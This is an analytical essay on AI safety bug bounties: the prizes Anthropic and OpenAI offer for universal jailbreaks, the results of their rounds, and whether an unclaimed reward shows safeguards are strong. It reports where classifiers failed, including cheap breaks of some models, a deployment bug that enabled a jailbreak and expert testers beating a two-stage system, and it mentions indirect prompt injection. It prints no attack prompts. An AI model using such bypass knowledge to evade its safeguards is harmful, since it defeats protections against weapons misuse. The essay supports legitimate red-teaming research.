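# Bounty size, attacker payoff, and what an unclaimed reward shows about AI safeguards

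## Bounties, bypasses and what an unclaimed reward is said to show

A safeguard bounty is money an AI company offers to outsiders who can get its model to give dangerous help, such as advice on making a biological weapon, and who report how they did it. Anthropic and OpenAI both run one. Sometimes nobody claims the main prize, and the company or a reader of its safety documents takes that as a sign that the protections work. It may well be, but most entrants are not the people the protections exist to stop, and a criminal group or a state might value a working method at many times the prize.

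### Safeguards and bypasses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone do serious harm. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving such help. Refusal training, for instance, teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. A company can also add classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous uses. Making a classifier stricter usually means blocking more harmless questions too, so the safeguards on a paid product are a compromise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and the hope is that the holes do not line up.

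A *bypass*, mostly called a "jailbreak" in the field, is a method that gets harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. Many bypasses work on one question but fail on the next because they depend on the first question's wording or context. A *universal jailbreak* is a single bypass that works across many harmful questions. Sharma and colleagues require it to work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a subject and to draw out detailed, specific answers, so that the attacker in effect has a model with no safeguards. Whether a jailbreak is universal therefore depends on the subject. In a bounty, it depends on a list of questions, because the company has to fix a set and count the answers, as Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explained when the company first offered money for universal jailbreaks.

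Companies worry most about broad bypasses in biology and in chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because an amateur who wants to do harm needs a model's help more than an expert does. Sharma and colleagues argue that amateurs cannot check whether an answer is right, have questions at every stage of a long process, and need exact instructions where an expert could make do with a hint. A narrow bypass gets them through one stage but not the next.

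Suppose a process has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting full answers at all ten is then about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise it to nearly 100%. The ten steps are only for illustration, but the 60% comes from Sharma and colleagues, who took it from the best tester in an Anthropic bounty and built a more elaborate model on it. They rightly call their model illustrative too, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

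Several other companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the same report's caveat that it is much less clear how far such help raises the real danger, since making a weapon has practical barriers that no chatbot removes. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out that a bypass narrower than a universal jailbreak is also dangerous when it is aimed at a high-risk subject, and a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives nobody a reason to report it.

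### From offer to payment

A *bounty* is a standing offer of money for reporting a flaw to the owner of the system. AI companies took the idea from software security, where firms have long paid strangers to report bugs, and they still run bounties for software bugs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a bounty for faults in OpenAI's software, so the payouts it reports don't show what the company pays someone who persuades a model to help with a weapon.

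A safeguard bounty's scope sets which model and subject it covers and what counts as success, and these terms can be narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get answers to all five of its biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and it covered the model in only one desktop application. A method that needed a different prompt for each question would not have won the top prize, even if it might have been useful to an attacker.

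Most of these bounties are closed to casual entrants. Anthropic received 800 applications for the one that Sharma and colleagues describe, and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 took an active part. Under Anthropic's current scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted testers get free use of a model behind the same classifiers that protect the company's most advanced public model. They also sign a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they tried or found. They may say in public that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not publish a bypass without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

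Testers who think they have succeeded send in a report, in Anthropic's case through HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties for other companies. Judging these reports is awkward because the company has to decide how harmful an answer is without anyone trying to follow it, whereas a software bug either lets an intruder in or does not. Sharma and colleagues collected answers from a version of the model without safeguards, used them to write a marking scheme, and had a language model mark the testers' answers against it. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of an average answer from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers then learned which answers had passed and could try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

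The reward is paid at the end of the process, and the advertised sum is the maximum. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale and judges reports at its sole discretion. In its GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI reserved the full prize for the first complete success and could grant smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. Maximum rewards have ranged from $15,000 in Anthropic's 2024 offer to the $50,000 that OpenAI (2026) announced in July for its biology programme.

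An *unclaimed reward* is a bounty for which nobody has made a qualifying report in the stated period. Testers may still have got some harmful answers, and the company may have paid for them, even though none qualified for the main prize.

### Prizes and wages

Bounties are one form of red-teaming, in which friendly people attack a system to find its weak points. The terms are used loosely, and Sharma and colleagues call their bounty entrants "red teamers". The difference that matters when interpreting a result is how the testers are paid. In *paid red-teaming*, a company hires testers by the job or by the hour and pays them whether or not they break anything. A bounty pays only for success, so a tester who spends a month and finds nothing earns nothing.

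That changes who carries the risk and how people behave. Somebody on a wage has reason to keep going through a stretch when nothing works, but a bounty hunter motivated by money has reason to stop once the likely winnings no longer justify the time. That point comes sooner when the safeguards look stronger. Bounties can, however, attract people the company has never heard of, with ideas its own contractors lack.

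A company that buys red-teaming also knows how much work it paid for, while a bounty sponsor has to estimate it. Sharma and colleagues estimated their testers' effort from usage logs, calibrated against a survey that paid $50 a response, and got a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The estimate doesn't measure the testers' skill or show how many of those hours they spent on the same few ideas.

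Companies often use both approaches, along with testing by public bodies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, acknowledges red-teamers who worked with support from HackerOne and, separately, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI. When a hired or official team finds nothing, one can at least ask who looked and for how long, whereas with a bounty the answer depends on who thought it worth entering.

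### The inference and the objection

The simplest version of the inference is that a system is secure if a company offered a prize for breaking it and nobody won. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described almost exactly this reasoning, and rejected it, in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* in 1998. AI companies word their claims more carefully. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper by Sharma and colleagues, reported that "no universal jailbreak was discovered" in the bounty. It also described the prototype as "robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming". A reader can take that phrase as restating the result, or as a claim about how the system would fare against any attacker, which would depend on the inference.

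The objection is that an unclaimed reward has several possible explanations. The safeguards may be strong. Too few people may have heard of the offer, the rules may have excluded methods that work, or the prize may have been too small to attract the people who could have won it. Someone may also have succeeded and kept quiet. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply to Schneier, suggested that using a discovery later could pay better than reporting it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers similar explanations for another OpenAI bounty, which mostly concerns AI agents and had rewarded six reports since it opened. The post gives robust systems as the likeliest reason for so few, but adds that OpenAI publishes too little about accepted and rejected reports for an outsider to tell. Sharma and colleagues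 partly concede the point about money. They say their testers, who were paid once they got answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, might have found more powerful attacks "given sufficient incentives".

### How much weight silence can bear

An unclaimed reward can still be evidence, but its strength varies. The *evidential weight* of an observation is how far it should move a person's belief. The standard measure of this weight is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

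Suppose a household thinks there is a 50% chance that it has mice in the kitchen, sets a trap, and finds it empty in the morning. If there are no mice, the trap is certain to be empty. If there are mice and the bait is a stale cracker that they ignore four nights out of five, the trap will still be empty 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, and the household should raise its confidence that it has no mice from 50% to about 56%. If the bait is instead peanut butter, which we can assume mice ignore only one night in ten, the ratio is 10 and confidence should rise to about 91%. An empty trap is stronger evidence that there are no mice when the bait is more likely to attract them.

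How much an unclaimed bounty shows about a safeguard depends on how likely the prize was to go unclaimed even if a bypass existed. If that was likely, the lack of a claim is only weak evidence that there is no bypass. The size of the reward matters because it helps attract people to search, but even a large prize can go unclaimed despite a bypass if few people are allowed to compete for it.

### Rewards, costs and payoffs

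Comparing the bait with what real attackers stand to gain takes five quantities. The *posted reward* is the maximum sum that the bounty advertises. The *effective reward* is what a successful finder can expect to get: the posted reward, marked down for the chance of not being paid it, plus whatever the credit and the right to publish are worth to that person. Someone else may report first, or the judges may disagree about what counts, and an NDA can take away most of the value of publishing. A posted $30,000 with an even chance of payment and $1,000 worth of credit comes to an effective $16,000. (These figures, and the ones that follow from them below, are invented.)

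The *cost to break* is the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and use a bypass, counting time and failed attempts. It depends on the system and the state of the art, and although nobody observes it directly, tests can put a ceiling on it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, which puts a ceiling on the cost to break those two. They did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this shows only that the methods they used failed. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

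The *attacker payoff* is how much more a working bypass is worth to a given attacker than that attacker's next best option. A bypass of a well-defended model adds a great deal if no other model is capable enough for the job, but little if a textbook, or a model that anyone can break for $300, gives the same help, however alarming the bypassed model's output looks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale that grades a jailbreak partly by the gain in capability it brings, alongside its scope and how easily people can deploy it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*).

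The *incentive gap* is the difference between the effective reward and the attacker payoff, and it varies by attacker. For a bored teenager, it may be zero, or the bounty may even be worth more than the bypass. Suppose the safeguards behind the $30,000 bounty would cost $40,000 to break, and a bypass is worth $400,000 to some criminal group. A researcher who works for money will not spend $40,000 to earn an effective reward of $16,000, so the prize probably goes unclaimed. The group would still gain $360,000 if it has the skill or can hire someone who does.

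## What AI companies have offered for safeguard bypasses and what came back

Anthropic has offered money for universal jailbreaks since 2024, and OpenAI since at least July 2025. Both have raised their top reward, Anthropic from $15,000 to $35,000 and OpenAI from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic has published results from several rounds, including some in which people succeeded, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any results.

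Most rounds centred on one model. Anthropic (2025) announced its May 2025 round as a test of classifiers it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) gave the terms for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) later gave nearly identical terms for the company's next main model.

| Dates | Model | Posted reward | Who could enter | What counted as success | Outcome | Source |
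|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, about two months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | Up to $15,000 a report | 405 people by invitation | One method, ten questions | No universal jailbreak; $95,000 paid in all | Sharma and colleagues |
| 3–10 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first to pass every question by any means | Anyone | Eight questions | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 to four teams | Anthropic |
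| To 18 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to $25,000 | By invitation | A verified universal jailbreak on weapons topics | Probably four universal jailbreaks (see below) | Anthropic |
| March 2026 terms, continuing | Classifiers on Anthropic's most advanced public model | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | By application | Detailed answers to a list of biology questions | None given with the terms | Anthropic |
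| From July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to need several prompts | By application or invitation | One prompt, ten questions | None found | OpenAI |
| From September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same | By application or invitation | The same, without triggering moderation | None found | OpenAI |
| From April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | By application or invitation | One prompt, five questions | None found | OpenAI |
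| From 9 July 2026, continuing | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 | By application | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set biology challenge | None found | OpenAI |

### The 2024 prototype test

Nobody won the top reward in the 2024 test, but Anthropic paid out $95,000. Nearly $3,000 of that went to people who answered its survey about their hours, and the rest went to people whose methods worked on some of the ten questions.

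The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested let a fair amount through. Of the 113 reports the researchers received, nine got acceptable answers to more than six questions when an answer needed half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers needed full detail, no report got more than five, and no tester got more than six across all their reports.

The choice of questions mattered a lot. Only four reports contained an acceptable answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty contained one to the easiest. Without the two or three hardest questions, someone might have won against the same safeguards. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many of them a method must get answered before the company should worry.

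Much of the best reports' success also came from how they were graded. Some testers submitted very long answers that gained marks through volume, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation, not the safeguards, was the weakest part of the program. This makes the partial successes look less alarming, since many of the answers were less useful than their scores suggest. But it also means that testers put some of their effort into beating the grading scheme, because Anthropic's payments depended on it, and a real attacker would spend that time differently.

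One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but an attacker who found the same mistake in a live product would have got the same answers. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked on the later versions of the classifiers, found that ordinary bugs can create effective jailbreaks, so they now list reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

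The largest reservation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype was too strict for practical use, so the unclaimed $15,000 is evidence only about a system that customers were never going to use.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no prize money at the start, but on 5 February, two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

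Nobody passed every question in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One was a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, whose method Anthropic judged to be universal. Anthropic called another entrant's method borderline, because the entrant had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and change the method substantially for some of the others. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid both advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the two entrants who won neither.

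If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic's $20,000 reward would have gone unclaimed. The classifiers did not change during the week, so the weakness the winners used was there on the first day.

The successes came a few days after the prize money was offered, and the offer may have contributed to them. But entrants had also had more time to work by then, and it isn't clear from the announcement when the winners started or whether they would have continued without a prize.

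Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. As in 2024, entrants got more feedback than a real attacker would, this time from an automatic grader. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and then fixed the weakness. Both points are fair, but a real attacker does not have to finish within a week and may not need all eight answers.

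### Why the two results do not show what a larger reward does

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 and got no universal jailbreak, then offered $20,000 and got one. These results don't show that the larger reward made the difference, because nearly everything else about the test changed too.

The public demo probably used different safeguards from the prototype attacked in 2024. Anthropic did not specify which classifiers guarded the demo, but its subject matches that of an updated version built to block chemical-weapons information. That version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Even so, when Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the 2024 attacks against classifiers built with the updated method, the classifiers stopped more of the attacks than the prototype had. The researchers warn, however, that the testers had designed those attacks for the prototype,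 and people who could target the new version might have done better.

The rules also differed. In 2024 a tester had to answer ten questions about several kinds of weapon, and for most of the programme could resubmit once after feedback. The public challenge had eight questions about one kind of weapon, and participants could consult an automatic grader along the way. Anthropic scaled payments to the number of questions answered in 2024, so testers could earn money for partial success, but in February the advertised money went only to whoever finished first.

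Anthropic chose the entrants in 2024 and let everyone in in 2025. The published totals of 183 and 339 participants were counted differently, so they don't show that the field nearly doubled. For the 183, Sharma and colleagues counted people who had sent at least 15 queries and whom the classifiers had blocked at least three times. The public challenge's total of 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question on Anthropic's chart, so it may leave out everyone who tried that question and failed.

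The amount of work does not explain the difference either. Anthropic estimates that participants in the public challenge, which yielded a universal jailbreak, spent about 3,700 hours over one week. That is less than the central estimate of 4,720 hours over two months for the 2024 test.

Two results with this many differences between them are not enough to isolate the effect of the reward. If anything, fewer questions, quicker feedback and open entry all made the public challenge easier to win, so the extra $5,000 is one of the less likely explanations for the different results. Testing the effect of money would require at least two groups of similar people attacking the same system under the same rules for different rewards.

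### What Anthropic's later rounds found

The May 2025 programme raised the top reward to $25,000 and was again limited to invited entrants, including people from the 2024 test. It ended on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme that covered Claude Opus 4. The announcement included no results.

Cunningham and colleagues give results for four successive versions of the classifiers, all tested through bounties with top payments of between $25,000 and $35,000. They do not name the programmes, but the first version guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the second guarded Claude Opus 4. The two programmes of May 2025 involved the same models, so they are very probably the bounties that tested those two versions.

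Their main measure is what they call a high-risk vulnerability, a method that gets acceptable answers, by the 2024 standard, to more than five of eight questions. They counted attempts only from people the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude anyone using the free access for something other than testing.

| Version of the classifiers | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty entrants |
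|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate checks on questions and answers) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier (reads the answer together with the question) | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage (a cheap check passes suspicious cases to a better one) | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production grade (the cheap check reads the model's internal activity) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

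People repeatedly claimed success against Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. The finders of the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The universal jailbreak that beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 for the two-stage and production-grade versions. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones, and increased the payment by 5% for each answer that reached three-quarters of an unguarded model's detail. Entrants got practice questions and the marking schemes, which Cunningham and colleagues say improved the quality of reports. Four of the eight target questions were new.

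Entrants found no universal jailbreak in either system. In this series, a higher reward went with fewer successes, the reverse of the pattern in the two early tests. The safeguards had presumably improved, and it is implausible that the extra money discouraged entrants. As in the early tests, several things changed at once, so comparing results by reward size alone is misleading.

The paper's most informative result, reported in a footnote, is that expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty entrants had found none, although they were selected and experienced, made 569,000 attempts, and were offered up to $35,000.

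This case shows that, in practice, a usable bypass can exist even when no one wins the bounty. Without the footnote, readers could not have learned of this weakness in the two-stage system from the bounty results. The case does not prove that $35,000 was too little, because the experts may have had better tools or more skill than the entrants, and a larger sum might not have supplied either.

The production-grade system has the best record of the four. It faced an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" in it. It also flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. A company can therefore sell it, which makes its result more useful than the 2024 prototype's.

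The numbers are small, though. If the production-grade system were no better than the last-generation one, which had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average and none about a third of the time. The single high-risk vulnerability is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement, because the old rate would produce 3.7 on average and one or none only about 12% of the time. These calculations treat every attempt as independent and equally good, which is certainly wrong when one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so they probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

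Anthropic's continuing programme keeps the $35,000 maximum and covers biological threats. The maximum applies to each new universal jailbreak, so a second person who finds a different method could still be paid. Anthropic says one aim is to test whether its monitoring detects an attack, which can't be judged from the number of paid reports alone.

### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI kept its top reward at $25,000 for a year while it changed what people had to do to earn it. For the ChatGPT agent bounty, they had to find one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. For GPT-5, the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI halved the number of questions. It also dropped the $10,000 prize for a team that got them all answered using several prompts, which had been the only fixed payment for a method short of a universal jailbreak.

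In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the top reward to $50,000 and turned the GPT-5.5 round into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. Earlier applicants did not have to reapply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have launched a newer bounty for bypasses by mid-November 2026.

OpenAI does not report a winner, a number of entrants or a partial award in any of these four announcements. News coverage does not appear to include this information either, although OpenAI may have reported results in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes alongside new models. Judging by the announcements alone, the $25,000 rewards may have gone unclaimed, or people may have won them under a confidentiality agreement.

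The increase to $50,000 doesn't help decide between these possibilities. A company might double a reward because nobody had won it and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had won and it wanted to hear about the next method before anyone else did. OpenAI explains the bounty only as part of its work to strengthen its biology safeguards.

### Larger sums for other kinds of flaw

OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak and more for some software flaws. In November 2026 it raised its software bounty, and press coverage led with a maximum of $172,000, which includes bonuses and applies only to exceptional findings. Help Net Security reports base payments of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw and up to $30,000 for other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT. The jailbreak reward is therefore half the top base payment but more than OpenAI pays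 for most critical software flaws.

OpenAI's software programme also encourages people to keep taking part. It pays a multiplier for well-documented reports, has a five-tier loyalty scheme, and offered to top up recent payments that would have been larger under the new rates. A specialist can plan a year's work around these terms more easily than around one large prize that may never pay out.

Companies set bounties partly by what it takes to attract specialists, and people who find software flaws have many other programmes to choose from. The difference in bounties therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI considers a stolen password more serious than help with a biological weapon. But the comparison does show that OpenAI is willing to pay an outsider six figures for a single report.

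Programs also differ in who can enter. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI has a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hijacked AI agents, but it handles jailbreaks separately in occasional private campaigns.

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, offered a still larger sum in October 2026, when it opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The contest concerned *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post, hoping an AI agent will read and obey them. Unlike with the flaws in the table, the person using the agent is the victim, not the attacker. The $300,000 was the whole prize pool, so it gives little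 indication of what one bypass would earn.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Tests on agents now take more technical skill to set up. Fredrikson's company sells access to skilled testers, so he benefits somewhat if they are scarce, and he was talking mainly about agents. But if the pool of testers has also shrunk for biology bypasses, a reward that goes unclaimed in 2026 could partly reflect fewer capable entrants.

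Software bounties are also becoming easier for outsiders to learn from. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix and a week after the payment. Exceptions include special events that involve unreleased products. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises anything similar for bypasses. Some of that caution is justified, because a bypass that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. But a company could publish the number of entrants, the hours they worked and the sums it paid, as Anthropic did in 2025, without describing any methods.

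## The claim that an unclaimed reward sets a minimum cost of attack

The best argument for taking an unclaimed reward seriously comes from the economics of software security. If a company offers $20,000 for any way into its system and nobody claims the reward, presumably nobody can find a way in for less than that, so the reward sets a minimum cost of attack. Stuart Schechter of Harvard set out this argument in 2002, and Andy Ozment of Cambridge revised it in 2004. Both attached conditions, and AI companies' bounties meet only some of them.

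### Schechter's two bounds

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) wanted to give software buyers a number for comparing the security of products. Customers understood why they needed a firewall, but they couldn't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so developers had little reason to spend money on security. Lists of security features didn't help, because competitors quickly copied the features.

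Schechter's measure was the cost to break, which he applied to software flaws generally. Cryptographers already estimated this cost for ciphers by working out what an adversary would spend using the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. An attacker can make the same estimate before deciding whether to attack. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break should therefore be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. Schechter added in a footnote that this holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

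A reward that somebody claims puts an upper bound on the cost to break. Suppose a firm offers $5,000 for a working attack on a product, and a tester sells the firm one. Schechter reasoned that a criminal could have bought the same attack at the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000 and probably less. He imagined companies using this reasoning against each other's products.

On this reasoning, the classifiers in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 cost at most $20,000 to break, because Anthropic paid that much for a universal jailbreak. The argument assumes that the seller doesn't care who the buyer is. Someone who would give Anthropic a bypass for $20,000 and public credit might refuse to sell it to a criminal at any price. Still, a criminal with similar skills could do the same work, so the payment is decent evidence that the cost was not much higher.

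The upper bound can also be very loose. In 1997 volunteers won a prize from RSA Data Security, an encryption company, by cracking the 56-bit version of its RC5 cipher. The New York Times (1997) reported that this took about 250 days on tens of thousands of people's idle computers. *Re: A better DES challenge* quotes a message from a few months earlier in which the cryptographer Matt Blaze complained about a similar contest. He wrote that winners of these contests use general-purpose machines that are poorly suited to the job, so their effort greatly overstates how hard the search is.

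The lower bound is harder to establish, because the company has to offer a fixed reward for every distinct flaw and repair each one until the reports stop. Schechter argued that anyone who believes they can find a flaw for less than the reward will look for one, for the profit. Anyone who finds one will make more by reporting it than by selling it to a criminal who offers less. Once the company has fixed every flaw it knows about, it can claim that its system costs at least the reward to break.

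Anthropic's continuing programme is fairly close to this design because it pays for each new universal jailbreak, while OpenAI's $25,000 rounds promised the full sum only to the first person to succeed. But neither company pays its top reward for a narrower jailbreak, so at best an unclaimed reward sets a minimum price for a universal jailbreak on the company's own list of questions. Entrants in Anthropic's 2024 test got some of the ten questions answered, and the unclaimed $15,000 does not set a minimum cost for doing that.

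Schechter's example of a lower bound was the reward of up to $200,000 that RSA offered for breaking the keys used in its cryptosystem. He called the bound "reassuring" and thought it might have helped the system become an industry standard. But a government that could break those keys might have read messages worth far more than $200,000 to it, and would have had no reason to collect the prize.

### How much a reward can protect

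Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, turned the lower bound into a rule that customers can safely use a product to protect information whose total worth is no more than the unclaimed reward. He reasoned that a rational criminal who finds a flaw would rather collect the reward legally than risk prison for the same money. The total has to include every customer and installation, because one flaw may let an attacker into all of them.

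Ozment gave the example of an imaginary company that tells the trade press its reward has reached $1,018 without anyone claiming it. Sales rise dramatically, although its customers have more than $1,018 to protect between them. Ozment conceded that this would almost certainly be true of any widely used product. He thought the number was mainly useful for comparing products, since one with an unclaimed $250 reward is more secure than a competitor's that somebody will break for $100.

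The theory therefore already accounts for the limit on what attackers stand to gain. Ozment even noted that a company would never hear about flaws that the finder would rather exploit than report, or that would sell for more on the black market. Schechter's research group made a similar distinction in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), arguing that rewards can measure the strength of a piece of software, but that the risk of running it also depends on the number of adversaries and their incentives.

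In the earlier example of the unclaimed $30,000 bounty, it would be correct to say that the safeguards cost at least $30,000 to break, but the criminal group would still profit from breaking them. The company could offer a larger reward to close the incentive gap, but only up to a point. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), an economic model of bug bounties, finds that once attackers have a large enough advantage, the bounty needed to compete with them is no longer worthwhile for the vendor. That point depends partly on how much the vendor itself would lose from a breach. Most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people, so an AI company that considered only its own losses would stop raising the reward too soon.

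The argument works better if the company first specifies the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a hypothetical AI company could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The attacker in this example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company offers a bounty for jailbreaks and also buys them on the black market whenever the price falls below what such a novice might spend.

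An unclaimed reward could be quite useful evidence about what novices can buy. If nobody will supply a bypass for less than $35,000, a novice with $30,000 can't buy one. The novice might still get one free from a friend or an online forum, so the company would also need to watch for free bypasses, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. They restrict their argument to novices, and require a red team that is more competent than the average novice, competitively resourced and well incentivised. The company would need a separate argument for a state with a laboratory and a budget.

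Ozment also listed what he called five fundamental shortcomings of Schechter's market. The main one is expense. A company that advertises a $20,000 assurance must be willing to pay $20,000 for every new flaw, and reports often surge after release because customers use a product in ways its testers didn't. Frequent repairs can also make the product look insecure, even if they make it safer. The company starts paying for reports that some people used to send for free, and handing out test copies makes it easier to use the product without buying it.

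The fifth shortcoming came from Eric Rescorla, who questioned whether finding flaws makes software safer. If flaws turn up at random, testers may not find the ones that attackers would have found. Ozment thought it more likely that some flaws are easier to find than others, so that testers and attackers tend to find the same ones, but he called for more research.

Most of these are reasons for a company not to run such a market, and they do little to weaken the inference from an unclaimed reward. The surge after release does weaken it, because a reward that went unclaimed while a few hundred people tested a prototype is poor evidence about a product that millions of people will use.

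### When searching is worthwhile

An unclaimed reward sets a minimum cost of attack only if capable people know about the offer, can enter, expect to be paid, consider the search worth their time, and report what they find. They also need enough time to search, as the late successes in Anthropic's public challenge showed.

A contest may exclude capable people because they work for the sponsor. Outside volunteers may take months or years to find a weakness that an insider with access to the source code could find in hours, according to eWeek's *Hacker Challenges Are an Extremely Poor Testing Technique*. Schechter defined the cost to break as the lowest cost for *anyone*, so a contest limited to outsiders can greatly overestimate it.

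For those who can enter, a simple condition describes when the search pays:

p(qR + B) > wh + F

Here *p* is the searcher's chance of finding a qualifying bypass. The effective reward is *qR + B*, where *R* is the posted reward, *q* is the chance of being paid it, and *B* is the value of credit and publication. On the other side, *w* is what the searcher could earn per hour elsewhere, *h* is the number of hours the search takes, and *F* is the fixed cost of joining, such as applying and learning how the system works.

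Suppose a company posts $50,000, and a specialist thinks she would have a 70% chance of being paid if she succeeded. She values the credit at $2,000, so the effective reward is $37,000. She gives herself a 25% chance of finding a bypass in 100 hours, could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, and would spend $1,000 on joining. Her expected winnings are $9,250 and her costs are $11,000, so she stays away. (These numbers are invented too.)

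Dividing both sides of the condition by *p* shows what her absence means:

(wh + F)/p < qR + B

The left side is now the cost of the search divided by its chance of success, which is roughly the average cost of finding a bypass. If four people like her searched and one succeeded, they would have spent a total of $44,000 to find one bypass. That is less than the posted $50,000 but more than the effective $37,000, so none of them has a financial reason to start.

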